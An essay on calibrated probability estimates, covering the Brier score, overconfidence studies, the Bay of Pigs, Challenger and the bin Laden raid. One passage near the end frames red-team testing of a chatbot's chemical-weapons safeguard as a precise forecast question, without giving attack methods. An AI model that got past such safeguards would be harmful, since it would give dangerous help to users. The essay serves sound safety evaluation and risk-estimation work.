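# Stated success probabilities and how to produce calibrated estimates of risk

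## What a probability claims and how it can be checked

A stated probability is a chance of success or failure that someone gives to a decision-maker, either as a number ("80%") or in words ("a fair chance", "very low risk"). Engineers state probabilities that a valve will fail, doctors that a diagnosis is correct, intelligence analysts that an attack will occur, and AI developers that their systems will cause serious harm. Meteorologists were comparing stated probabilities with the weather that followed by 1906. Psychologists began studying stated probabilities in the 1950s and decision analysts in the 1960s, and most of the vocabulary for judging a probability comes from these fields.

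A stated probability matters because a decision can depend on it. Suppose a precaution costs $1,000 and fully prevents a loss of $20,000. Without it, the expected loss is $20,000 times the probability of the bad event, so the precaution is worth taking when that probability is above 1/20, or 5%. A manager who is told the probability is 2% skips the precaution. If the event actually happens in 8% of such cases, she has saved $1,000 but taken on an expected loss of $1,600. If she had been told 30%, the error would have done no harm, because the precaution is worth taking at both 8% and 30%.

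Most errors in stated probabilities may well be harmless. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1976 research review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, cites work by von Winterfeldt and Edwards showing that in most real decisions fairly large errors make little difference to the expected gain. The review describes two situations where errors matter. One is a choice whose payoff changes sharply near a threshold probability. For example, if treatment A is better whenever the patient's chance of having condition A is at least 40%, a doctor who says 45% when he should have said 35% gives the wrong treatment. The other is a decision with very large stakes, such as one about nuclear power.

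### What the number claims

Nobody can look up the correct probability that a particular plan will succeed, because the plan will run only once. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite Mill and Keynes among those who doubt that anyone can assign a probability to a unique event, but point out that people can report beliefs about such events (Greece leaving the eurozone, for example) and that policy decisions rest on beliefs like these. Lichtenstein and colleagues also take the subjective view that a probability is a degree of belief, with no "right" value in the world to compare it with. But a person who states many probabilities leaves a record that anyone can check.

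Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events a calibrated estimator calls 80% likely, about 80% happen. An estimator is overconfident if only 70% of them happen and underconfident if 95% do. To measure calibration, researchers collect many probability estimates for statements whose truth they already know or will soon learn. They group the estimates by probability (60% to 69%, for example) and plot the average probability in each group against the share of statements that turned out to be true.

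Calibration alone is easy to achieve by using the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of comparable cases, called the reference class. If 60 of the last 100 similar projects met their goals, the base rate is 60%, though choosing the class takes some care. Someone who answers "60%" for every new project will be well calibrated as long as projects keep succeeding at that rate, but her estimates will never help anyone choose between two projects. They lack resolution, which is how well an estimator gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not.

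### One outcome and a series

If an estimator gives a project a 90% chance of success and it fails, that alone shows very little, since one in ten of her 90% estimates should fail. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that one false proposition does not invalidate a probability of 0.7, but that if a judge assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and most of them prove false, something is wrong with the judge.

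Checking a forecaster's stated probabilities often takes far fewer than 10,000 cases. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten projects a 90% chance of success, and six succeed. If 90% were right and the projects were independent, six or fewer would succeed only about 1.3% of the time. If all ten depended on the same late supplier, they would count as closer to one case than to ten.

Rare events are much harder to learn from. Suppose one analyst puts the risk of an accident at 1 in 1,000 per operation and another puts it at 1 in 100. The chance of 100 operations without an accident is about 90% if the first analyst is right and 37% if the second is. Such a run therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about two and a half, even though the estimates differ tenfold.

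Words are worse than numbers for making a checkable estimate, because no observed frequency can prove them wrong. In a 1958 experiment, Pollack and Decker had listeners rate their confidence on a six-point scale of phrases that began at "Positive I received the message correctly". Lichtenstein and colleagues remark that nobody can tell from such ratings whether a listener was well calibrated.

### The Brier score

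Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page paper from the US Weather Bureau, proposed a way to grade a series of probabilities with one number. In the form now most common, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

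Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and a record of certainties that all proved false scores 1. Anyone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original version added the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and scores in some older papers are double what today's version would give.

Six of the ten projects in the earlier example succeeded. For the estimator who said 90% each time, the gap is 0.1 for each success and 0.9 for each failure, so her score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. That is worse than if she had said 50% each time. A colleague who said 60% each time scores (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

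Neither estimator distinguished good projects from bad ones. Suppose a third estimator gave five of the projects an 80% chance of success, and four of them succeeded. She gave the other five a 40% chance, and two succeeded. Her score is 0.20. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts that explain such differences: the uncertainty in the set of events, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution.

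| Statements about the ten projects | Uncertainty | Calibration penalty | Resolution credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The uncertainty column is the base rate of success times the rate of failure (0.6 × 0.4), and is the same for everyone who faces these projects. The calibration penalty for the 90% estimator is (0.9 − 0.6)². The resolution credit is 0.2², or 0.04, because each group's success rate is 20 points above or below the overall 60%.

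Brier gave a real example of this. A forecaster made ten forecasts of rain, and it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19 on Brier's doubled scale. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored worse, at 0.42, even though the forecaster could only have known the 30% afterwards.

Brier's main worry was that forecasters play the system, saying whatever will earn a good grade in place of what they think. His score removes the reason to do so. Suppose an estimator believes the chance is *p* and says *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and costs her (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and costs her q². Her expected score is therefore

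p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change the term p(1 − p). The term (q − p)² is zero when she states exactly what she believes and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Squaring the gap keeps exaggerated estimates from scoring better. With the plain average gap, the estimator who said 90% would score 0.42 and her colleague who said 60% would score 0.48, so the exaggerated figure would get the better, lower score. Someone who claimed certainty about all ten projects would do better still, at 0.40. Under the squared rule, that person also scores 0.40, but this is now the worst score of the three. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

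The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors about rare events. If an accident really happens once in 100 operations, an estimator who says 0.1% scores worse on average than one who says 1% by only (0.009)², or about 0.00008. Yet the lower estimate would lead someone to skip a precaution that is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.5%. Good Brier scores on everyday questions are therefore weak evidence that someone can tell a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 1,000.

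### How well people do without practice

Most people are very overconfident. In a classic 1969 experiment, Alpert and Raiffa asked groups made up mostly of Harvard Business School students, who already knew the fundamentals of decision analysis, to estimate ten unknown quantities. For each quantity, the students gave several values, including one that the truth had only a 1% chance of falling below and one that it had only a 1% chance of exceeding. About 2% of the true answers should have fallen outside these limits, but Lichtenstein and colleagues list the figure as 39% for two of the groups. Alpert and Raiffa then showed these students their results, urged them to spread their extreme values and gave them ten new quantities. The share of true answers outside the limits fell to 23%, still more than ten times what the students were claiming.

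The students also gave ranges that should have contained the true value half the time. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, quotes Alpert and Raiffa's finding that twice as many true values fell outside these ranges as inside. Alpert and Raiffa did not think that telling people to widen their ranges was enough, because the error varied so much between questions and individuals. This variation also makes it hard to correct a confident estimate by subtracting a standard amount.

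People can set ranges that are too narrow even when they have historical data. In a 1973 study by Brown, 31 people estimated quantities such as a future consumer price index with years of past values in front of them. Their ranges should have missed 2% of the true values but missed 42%. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the participants could have avoided every miss on 11 of the 14 questions by using the lowest and highest past values as their limits.

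People tend to be overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on easy ones, and weather forecasters have been very well calibrated. Between April 1967 and March 1968, the US Weather Bureau's rain forecasts for the period just ahead differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.03, in a sample of more than 16,800 forecasts. Murphy attributed this partly to years of experience with probabilities. Forecasters state them every day and see the outcome soon after. Someone who estimates whether a five-year programme will succeed gets very little of that practice, so her calibration is probably closer to the students' than to the forecasters'.

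### The chance, the uncertainty about it, and the argument behind it

A percentage can refer to the chance of an event, how sure someone is about that chance, or how much they trust the argument that produced it. People often confuse these, which can hide a large risk.

Suppose an engineer thinks a pump fails either 1% or 9% of the time and finds the two rates equally likely. Her estimate of the chance that it fails on the next use is the average, 5%. The spread between the rates doesn't affect that estimate, but it matters if she adds a backup pump of the same design. Both pumps share whichever rate is true, so the chance that both fail is the average of 0.01% (1% × 1%) and 0.81% (9% × 9%), which is 0.41%. Multiplying 5% by 5% would give 0.25%, which is too low.

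The 1974 Rasmussen report on nuclear power safety expressed the uncertainty in each failure rate as a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that if experts had set these ranges as narrowly as people did in experiments, the errors would compound from one level of the analysis to the next.

Confidence in the argument comes up most plainly in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines one as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. A developer typically writes it before a major decision, a third party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. The practice grew up in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, when critics complained that ticking off design rules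 did not make companies think through whether their systems were safe. It is now common in nuclear power and aviation. By 2024, developers of the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had taken an interest. Safety cases appeal to them because the systems change too fast for a fixed rulebook, and a safety case lets developers use whatever methods suit the system, provided they explain why the results are good enough. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work.

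Their sketch of an AI safety case separates the probability of harm from confidence in the safety argument. It sets unacceptable risk at a probability of 1 in 10 million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The confidence is how sure the developer is that each claim in the argument is true and that the system meets the objective. A developer might then report 90% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10 million. This does not mean a 10% chance of disaster, because a system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is bad. The board also can't take 1 in 10 million as the risk. Suppose the yearly risk would average 1 in 10,000 across the ways the argument might be wrong. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000, or about 1 in 100,000. That is a hundred times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is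 wrong.

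## How success figures reach decision-makers without their reasons

People who approve risky plans often see only the conclusion, so they can't allow for weaknesses in the argument behind it. Papers from the 1961 invasion of Cuba show that the conditions attached to a military judgment disappeared within two weeks. Before the 1986 Challenger accident, NASA's managers and engineers gave estimates of the same risk that differed by up to a factor of a thousand. In 2011, the president heard many estimates before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, but no one gave him a good way to combine them.

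### The "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

When John F. Kennedy became US president in January 1961, the CIA was training about a thousand Cuban exiles to land in Cuba and set off a revolt against Fidel Castro. On 3 February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, sent the Secretary of Defense an evaluation which concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

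The Chiefs attached conditions to this judgment. They thought the landing would probably go well, but that ultimate success would require a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. Without either, the Cuban Army could eventually destroy the beachhead. They listed the degree of popular support as unknown. They had not seen the exiles train and were relying on "second and third hand reports" of how well the force could fight, so they asked for a team of officers to go and look. The exiles had no amphibious training, and the Chiefs expected the force's supplies to be inadequate against moderate, determined resistance.

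Leaving out a condition can double the stated probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the invasion had a 60% chance of success if an uprising or reinforcements came and almost none otherwise, and that there was a 50% chance of at least one of them coming. The overall chance of success would be about 0.5 × 60%, or 30%. Someone who heard only the 60% would think the plan more likely to succeed than to fail.

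Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the operation, wrote his own paper on 17 February. It survives as an annex to the CIA's *Inspector General's Survey of Cuban Operation*. He quoted the Chiefs' "fair chance" and explained that success meant setting off a major revolt that would eventually win. That is a reasonable reading of the Chiefs, but he left out the second-hand reports and the Chiefs' warning that the beachhead would fall without an uprising or reinforcements. He wrote that if the revolt did not come, there was "every likelihood" that the exiles could carry on as a powerful guerrilla force.

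By the end of his paper, Bissell gave the exiles a "good chance" of either overthrowing Castro or at least causing a damaging civil war. He was now using a stronger phrase for a broader event. If the chance of overthrowing Castro were 30% and the chance of a civil war that left him in power were 35%, the chance of one or the other would be 65%. A hurried reader could easily take "good chance" to mean the chance of the overthrow alone.

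McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent Bissell's paper to Kennedy with a memo on 18 February (the copy cited in Gleijeses 1995, *Ships in the Night*). He also enclosed a paper by the State Department's Thomas Mann, who opposed the plan. Bundy told Kennedy he had put Bissell's paper on top because he thought the president leaned toward Mann's view, according to a National Security Archive chronology reposted by the A-Mark Foundation. Kennedy may have heard the Chiefs' conditions earlier, since he and his advisers had discussed their evaluation on 8 February. But Bundy told him that same day that the Defense Department and the CIA were "quite enthusiastic", according to the same chronology.

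The Chiefs had evaluated a landing at Trinidad, a town near mountains where the exiles could retreat. Kennedy wanted a less visible American role, and in March the CIA moved the landing about 100 miles west to the Bay of Pigs, a thinly populated area of swamp. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the Chiefs still preferred Trinidad but called the new plan "feasible". They warned that the site's inaccessibility might limit popular support, which they had said success depended on. The exiles could also no longer retreat to the mountains, and on 29 March Bissell told Kennedy that the whole force would have to leave if the landing failed. Even so, a review group under General Maxwell Taylor later concluded that belief in a guerrilla option had "greatly influenced" the decision to approve the plan.

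Three officers carried out the Chiefs' inspection of the exiles' camp in Guatemala and reported on 10 March that equipment, training and morale were generally good but that preparations for supply were inadequate. The inspection gave the Chiefs better evidence about the exiles than they had in February, but no evidence about whether Cubans would rise up.

Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days of the landing on 17 April. The failure is weak evidence about the Chiefs' original estimate, because they had judged a different landing and Kennedy had also called off a second air strike meant to destroy Castro's remaining planes. The case is useful because its documents show that officials kept using the Chiefs' judgment after its conditions had been left out and the plan had changed.

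### Did the Chiefs mean 30%?

Most retellings of this story give the "fair chance" a number. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2017) states that the Chiefs had privately agreed on about 30%. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the evaluation, later said he had expected readers to take "a fair chance" as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2014) adds that senior officials repeatedly cited the judgment over the following weeks without clearly understanding what it meant.

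The memorandum of 3 February contains no number, so it cannot confirm the 30%. That figure appears to come from Peter Wyden's 1979 history *Bay of Pigs*, for which Wyden interviewed many of the participants. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 25%, a number it takes from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. The difference hardly matters, but both numbers seem to rest on what Gray said after the invasion had failed, when a low estimate would have looked better than a high one.

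The memorandum's wording also fits a low number rather badly. The Chiefs introduced "fair chance" with "Despite the shortcomings", which usually leads to good news, and they called their assessment of initial military success favourable. It isn't clear which event they meant. In the summary, the "fair chance" is of "ultimate success", but in the supporting analysis it is of the narrower goal of holding the beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and inspire uprisings.

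Gray may well have meant 30%, but Kennedy's reading was natural. At a workshop some 60 years later, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked participants what "fair chance" meant. Their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. The poll was informal, but it suggests that a typical reader would have taken the phrase to mean about twice the chance that Gray said he intended.

### Challenger and the 1 in 100,000

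The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a seal in one of its solid rocket boosters had failed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

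NASA had a base rate from the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. He thought special care over parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that 1 in 1,000 was attainable with the technology of the time. Each shuttle had two boosters, so the risk of a booster failure per flight was double these rates.

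NASA officials rejected the comparison because the earlier rockets had carried no people. They wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials were treating a requirement as an estimate. They also said that crewed programmes used "engineering judgment" in place of numerical probabilities, but this doesn't explain why the engineers judged failure to be so much more likely than the officials did.

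Feynman collected separate estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which worked properly on the Challenger flight:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure from the main engines |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

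The Marshall engineers reported to the managers in the last row, whose estimate of the risk was more than 300 times lower. Rank explains only part of the variation in the estimates. Rocketdyne's engineers, whose company had built the engines, were far more optimistic than Marshall's.

Feynman estimated the risk from the shuttle's engines using a simple count and a guess that anyone can see and change. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously about 16 times, with 13 failures in the first half of that running time and 3 in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, so 250,000 seconds is 500 engine-missions, and one surprise in that time is a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. A shuttle has three engines, but the crew could survive some failures, so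 he put the risk for the mission as a whole at no less than 1 in 500. This did not yet include the problems that the engineers knew about but had not solved.

NASA officials relied heavily on the safe return of earlier flights. Hot gas had damaged the boosters' rubber seals on some of these flights, in one case eroding a seal by a third of its radius. A test had shown that a seal failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The designers expected no crack, so they have misunderstood something and cannot tell from this crack how deep the next one will go.

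Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. The 24 safe flights before it did little to show which risk estimate was right, since even a shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight has a 79% chance of surviving 24 flights. The accident favoured the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 by a factor of nearly 900, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at that risk and about 0.025% at 1 in 100,000. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

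### Too many numbers: the bin Laden raid

In early 2011, CIA analysts suspected that bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Obama heard several estimates of the probability that he was there. The lead analyst said 95%, and Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. A team assigned to look for other explanations went no higher than about 40%, and some accounts include an estimate of 30%. Obama told his advisers that the odds were about 50-50 and ordered the raid. He later said that the probabilities had disguised uncertainty instead of giving him useful information.

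Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser analysed the episode in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) and argue that a spread of probabilities always reduces to a single number. A president who hears several estimates can weight each by how much he trusts it and take the average. With equal weights, estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69%. The disagreement is no reason to move that figure to 50%, just as the spread in the pump's possible failure rates did not change the engineer's estimate.

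Whether 50% or 69% was the better estimate matters only if the difference would change the decision. Suppose finding bin Laden has benefit B and raiding the wrong house does harm C. The raid is worthwhile when p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C / (B + C). If the harm is half the benefit, the threshold is 33% and the raid is worthwhile at either estimate. If the harm is one and a half times the benefit, the threshold is 60%, and a president who rounds 69% down to 50% would wrongly reject the raid. Obama's decision to go ahead suggests that he considered a 50% chance high enough.

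Equal weights are only a starting point. If the estimators had each held different evidence pointing the same way, the combined probability should have been higher than the average. Morell said they all had the same evidence and differed because of their experience. People who had spent recent years successfully tracking terrorists were confident, while those who remembered the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction were wary. The two groups' past results on comparable questions would have helped Obama decide how much weight to give each.

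Friedman and Zeckhauser would keep a separate statement of confidence but put it to better use, telling the decision-maker how far the probability might move with more information. Suppose the estimate is 60% and another month of surveillance would raise it to 95% or lower it to 10%. The president then has a good reason to wait, provided the target stays put and the secret doesn't leak. If the month would leave the estimate between 58% and 62%, he gains almost nothing by waiting. The estimate is 60% in both cases, so he needs someone to tell him which one applies.

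All these numbers were about whether bin Laden was in the compound. The raid's chance of success also depended on helicopters, Pakistani defences and what the soldiers met inside. If there was a 69% chance that he was there and an 80% chance that the raid would work if he was, the chance of success was 55%. (The 80% is invented.)

### Advocates and confident speakers

Bissell was arguing for his own operation when he wrote of a "good chance". The last reassurance Kennedy received also came from someone involved in the operation, Marine Colonel Jack Hawkins, who had planned the military side of the invasion. On 13 April Hawkins telegraphed from Guatemala that he had grown more confident in the exiles' ability to win their first battles and to overthrow Castro. He called their leaders very confident and added, "I share their confidence." According to the State Department summary, the telegram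 largely removed the president's remaining doubts. Hawkins had just spent several days watching the exiles, so he knew something about their morale, but his telegram was poor evidence of whether other Cubans would join them.

Advocates who overstate a plan's chances need not be lying. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they have nothing to sell, a habit psychologists call the planning fallacy. In his review of the failed invasion, the CIA's inspector general recommended that a body separate from the agency's covert side, rather than the people running the operation, estimate the chances of every major plan. A board of senior officers, including some from the Pentagon and the State Department, would also make "cold, hard appraisals" at regular intervals. He wanted a fixed channel to carry both sets of estimates to national policymakers, since an independent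 estimate does no good if it stays inside the agency.

Listeners add to the problem by rewarding confidence. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone showed participants two imaginary financial advisers' forecasts of whether various stocks would rise, together with what the stocks did. The advisers were on the correct side of 50% equally often, but one gave more extreme probabilities than his results justified. Participants tended to prefer the extreme adviser and to think he knew more, even though his forecasts were worse by the Brier score.

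Confident people can lose credibility when others see them make a mistake. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had mock jurors judge witnesses who were sure or unsure of their memories. At first, the jurors found the sure witness more believable. When both witnesses turned out to be wrong about a detail, the sure one lost more credibility, because the unsure one had signalled some doubt. The jurors could make this correction because they saw the error, but a president who hears from a colonel for the first time has no comparable evidence.

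### What readers hear in probability words

The CIA had known for a decade that its readers misunderstood probability words. In 1951 its analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a senior figure in the office that produced the estimate, what the phrase meant. Kent said he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what probability they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

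Kent's remedy, published in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), was to tie a few phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" covered 40% to 60%, "probably not" 20% to 40%, and "almost certainly not" 2% to 12%. The scale has gaps (it has no phrase for 15%, for example). Many of Kent's colleagues did not want to commit to numbers, and the agency never fully adopted the scale.

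In the 1970s, readers still disagreed about what some probability phrases meant. Researchers gave 23 NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, a set of sentences that were identical except for the probability phrase, and asked for a percentage for each. The officers gave similar answers for "better than even" but widely different ones for several other phrases. Later studies with different readers found the same thing. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* cites a 1990 review by Mosteller and Youtz in which the middle half of readers' answers for "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

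US intelligence agencies now have an official scale, set out in the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, that matches seven levels of wording to seven probability ranges. The last column in the table shows the most that an analyst's expected Brier score can worsen if readers replace a well-calibrated probability with the middle of its range. It uses the result from the previous section that stating q when the chance is p worsens the expected score by (q − p)².

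| Standard phrase | Range | Largest expected loss in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 0.0004 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0.0056 |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0.0156 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 0.0025 |
| Likely | 55–80% | 0.0156 |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 0.0056 |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 0.0004 |

These losses matter when a decision depends on a difference within one range. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 10%, a manager who reads "very unlikely" cannot tell whether to take it. The scale also doesn't help with rare disasters, because it stops at 1%. The estimates that divided NASA's engineers and managers would both fall at the bottom of the scale or below it. Readers face the same difficulty when AI companies describe a risk as "very low".

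The directive also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Someone who reads "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high".

An official scale helps only if people use it while they read. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the directive's scale on 924 people in *Verbal Probabilities: Very Likely to Be Somewhat More Confusing than Numbers* (2019). With no guide to the phrases, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Neither a link to the full table nor a note that appeared when readers moved the mouse over a phrase helped much. Putting the range in brackets right after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the match to 66%.

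### The worry about false precision

Many analysts resist giving numerical probabilities because 63% sounds like the result of a measurement. They argue that "likely" is more honest if they can't tell 63% from 70%. This argument depends partly on whether forecasters can make such fine distinctions, which Friedman and his co-authors tested with 888,328 forecasts from a US-government-sponsored geopolitical tournament. They rounded each numerical forecast to fit a verbal scale and scored it again. If the fine differences had been noise, rounding would not have worsened the scores and might have improved them.

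Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, both on the scales that intelligence agencies recommend and under different scoring rules. Neither extreme probabilities nor short-range questions explained the loss. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy because their fine distinctions carried the most information. The result weakens the claim that political forecasts are too vague to express as numbers. But the tournament's questions resolved clearly and fairly soon, so it does not show that anyone can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 for an event with no history.

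The other half of the worry is that numbers will make decision-makers reckless. Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). They described risky actions and gave the chances in either words or numbers. The professionals who saw numbers were less willing to approve the action and more interested in gathering further information.

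In the same experiments, however, giving numbers made the professionals more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially those who were least accurate. Numbers therefore seem safer for people who read estimates than for untrained people who have to produce them. This is a good argument for training and scoring estimators rather than going back to words, which would mostly hide their mistakes.

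There is some evidence from Canada that a working intelligence service can forecast well. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a government unit whose analysts attached numerical probabilities to their judgments. Calibration and resolution were very good, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. The forecasts that missed were mostly too cautious. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than they had said, and this underconfidence was greater on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

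In most laboratory studies, by contrast, people are overconfident on hard questions. One explanation is that analysts answer to sceptical readers and suffer more for a confident mistake than for a correct forecast that was too cautious. The analysts gave few probabilities between 40% and 60%, though, so they were not simply hedging. The study has limitations, since Barnes had managed the unit and people who agree to have their forecasts scored may be unusually good at forecasting. It is still much better evidence for an intelligence service's numbers than most decision-makers receive.

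### What to ask before relying on a figure

Someone who receives a success figure can recover much of what is missing by asking a few questions:

- **Which event?** The answer should be specific enough that two people who disagree about the plan would later agree on whether it had succeeded. "Overthrow Castro" passes this test more easily than "ultimate success".
- **By when?** A 1% risk per flight is a 63% risk over 100 flights. A figure with no period attached could mean either.
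- **On what conditions?** Ask how likely each condition is and what happens if it fails. If the plan changes, the estimator should start again.
- **From what base rate?** Someone who says that past cases don't apply should explain what is different and how much the difference is worth. NASA's managers would have had to justify a risk thousands of times lower than the record of earlier rockets.
- **By what reasoning?** An outsider should be able to change one assumption and see what happens to the answer, as with Feynman's guess of one more surprise in 250,000 seconds. It also helps to ask what new information would move the figure most.
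- **From whom?** The recipient needs the name of the person who first made the estimate and of anyone who has reworded it since. If that person wants the plan to go ahead, a second estimate should come from someone who has no stake in it and has not seen the first.
- **With what record?** Ask for the estimator's earlier probabilities on similar questions, including the failures, and their Brier score if anyone has worked it out. Many estimators will have no such record. Their figure may still be the best one available, but the recipient should check how the decision would change if the true chance of failure were several times higher.

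## Defining the event and starting from a base rate

An estimator first needs to decide exactly which event the probability is about. She can then find out how often that event has happened in similar cases and adjust for how her case differs.

### Turning an aim into an event

Suppose an AI company is releasing a chatbot with a safeguard meant to stop it from explaining how to make chemical weapons. A director asks how likely it is that "the safeguard will hold". One colleague takes this to mean that no user will ever get a forbidden answer, and another takes it to mean that nobody will be hurt. They could answer 5% and 99% without disagreeing about any fact. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

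A better version of the director's question would be:

> Between 1 March and 31 August, will any of 20 hired testers get the model to answer 8 of the 10 questions on a sealed list of forbidden chemistry questions? Each tester works at least 40 hours through an ordinary customer account. An answer counts if two of three outside chemists judge it correct and usable. The question is void if the company withdraws the model or changes its safeguards before any tester succeeds.

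This question has a threshold (8 of 10), a deadline and a panel to decide whether the event happened. The conditions specify how hard the testers must try to break the safeguard, because a safeguard that nobody attacks will always hold. But the question is narrower than the director's worry, because real attackers may be more patient than the testers. The estimator still has to say how much a good result would reassure the director about real attackers.

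She also has to choose a unit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, list several, including failures per hour for a system that constantly controls something dangerous and failures per demand for an emergency system such as a reactor shutdown. They suggest that a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour for flight control, because failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

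A large risk can look tiny when it is stated per hour or per attempt. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at one per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years. If the chatbot's safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that it fails at least once in 5,000 attempts is over 99%.

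### The inside view and the outside view

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how many months the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He replied that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

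The expert already knew all this when he wrote his first estimate, but he didn't use it until someone asked. He had taken the inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of the plan. When he answered the question about earlier teams, he took the outside view, which starts from how similar projects turned out. The earlier teams' results implied at most a 60% chance of finishing, and almost no chance of finishing within 30 months.

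Kahneman and Dan Lovallo blame the inside view for the planning fallacy, which leads people to underestimate time, costs and risks, and to overestimate benefits. A plan describes how to succeed and rarely mentions the illness, resignation or change of minister that will delay it, because each is unlikely on its own.

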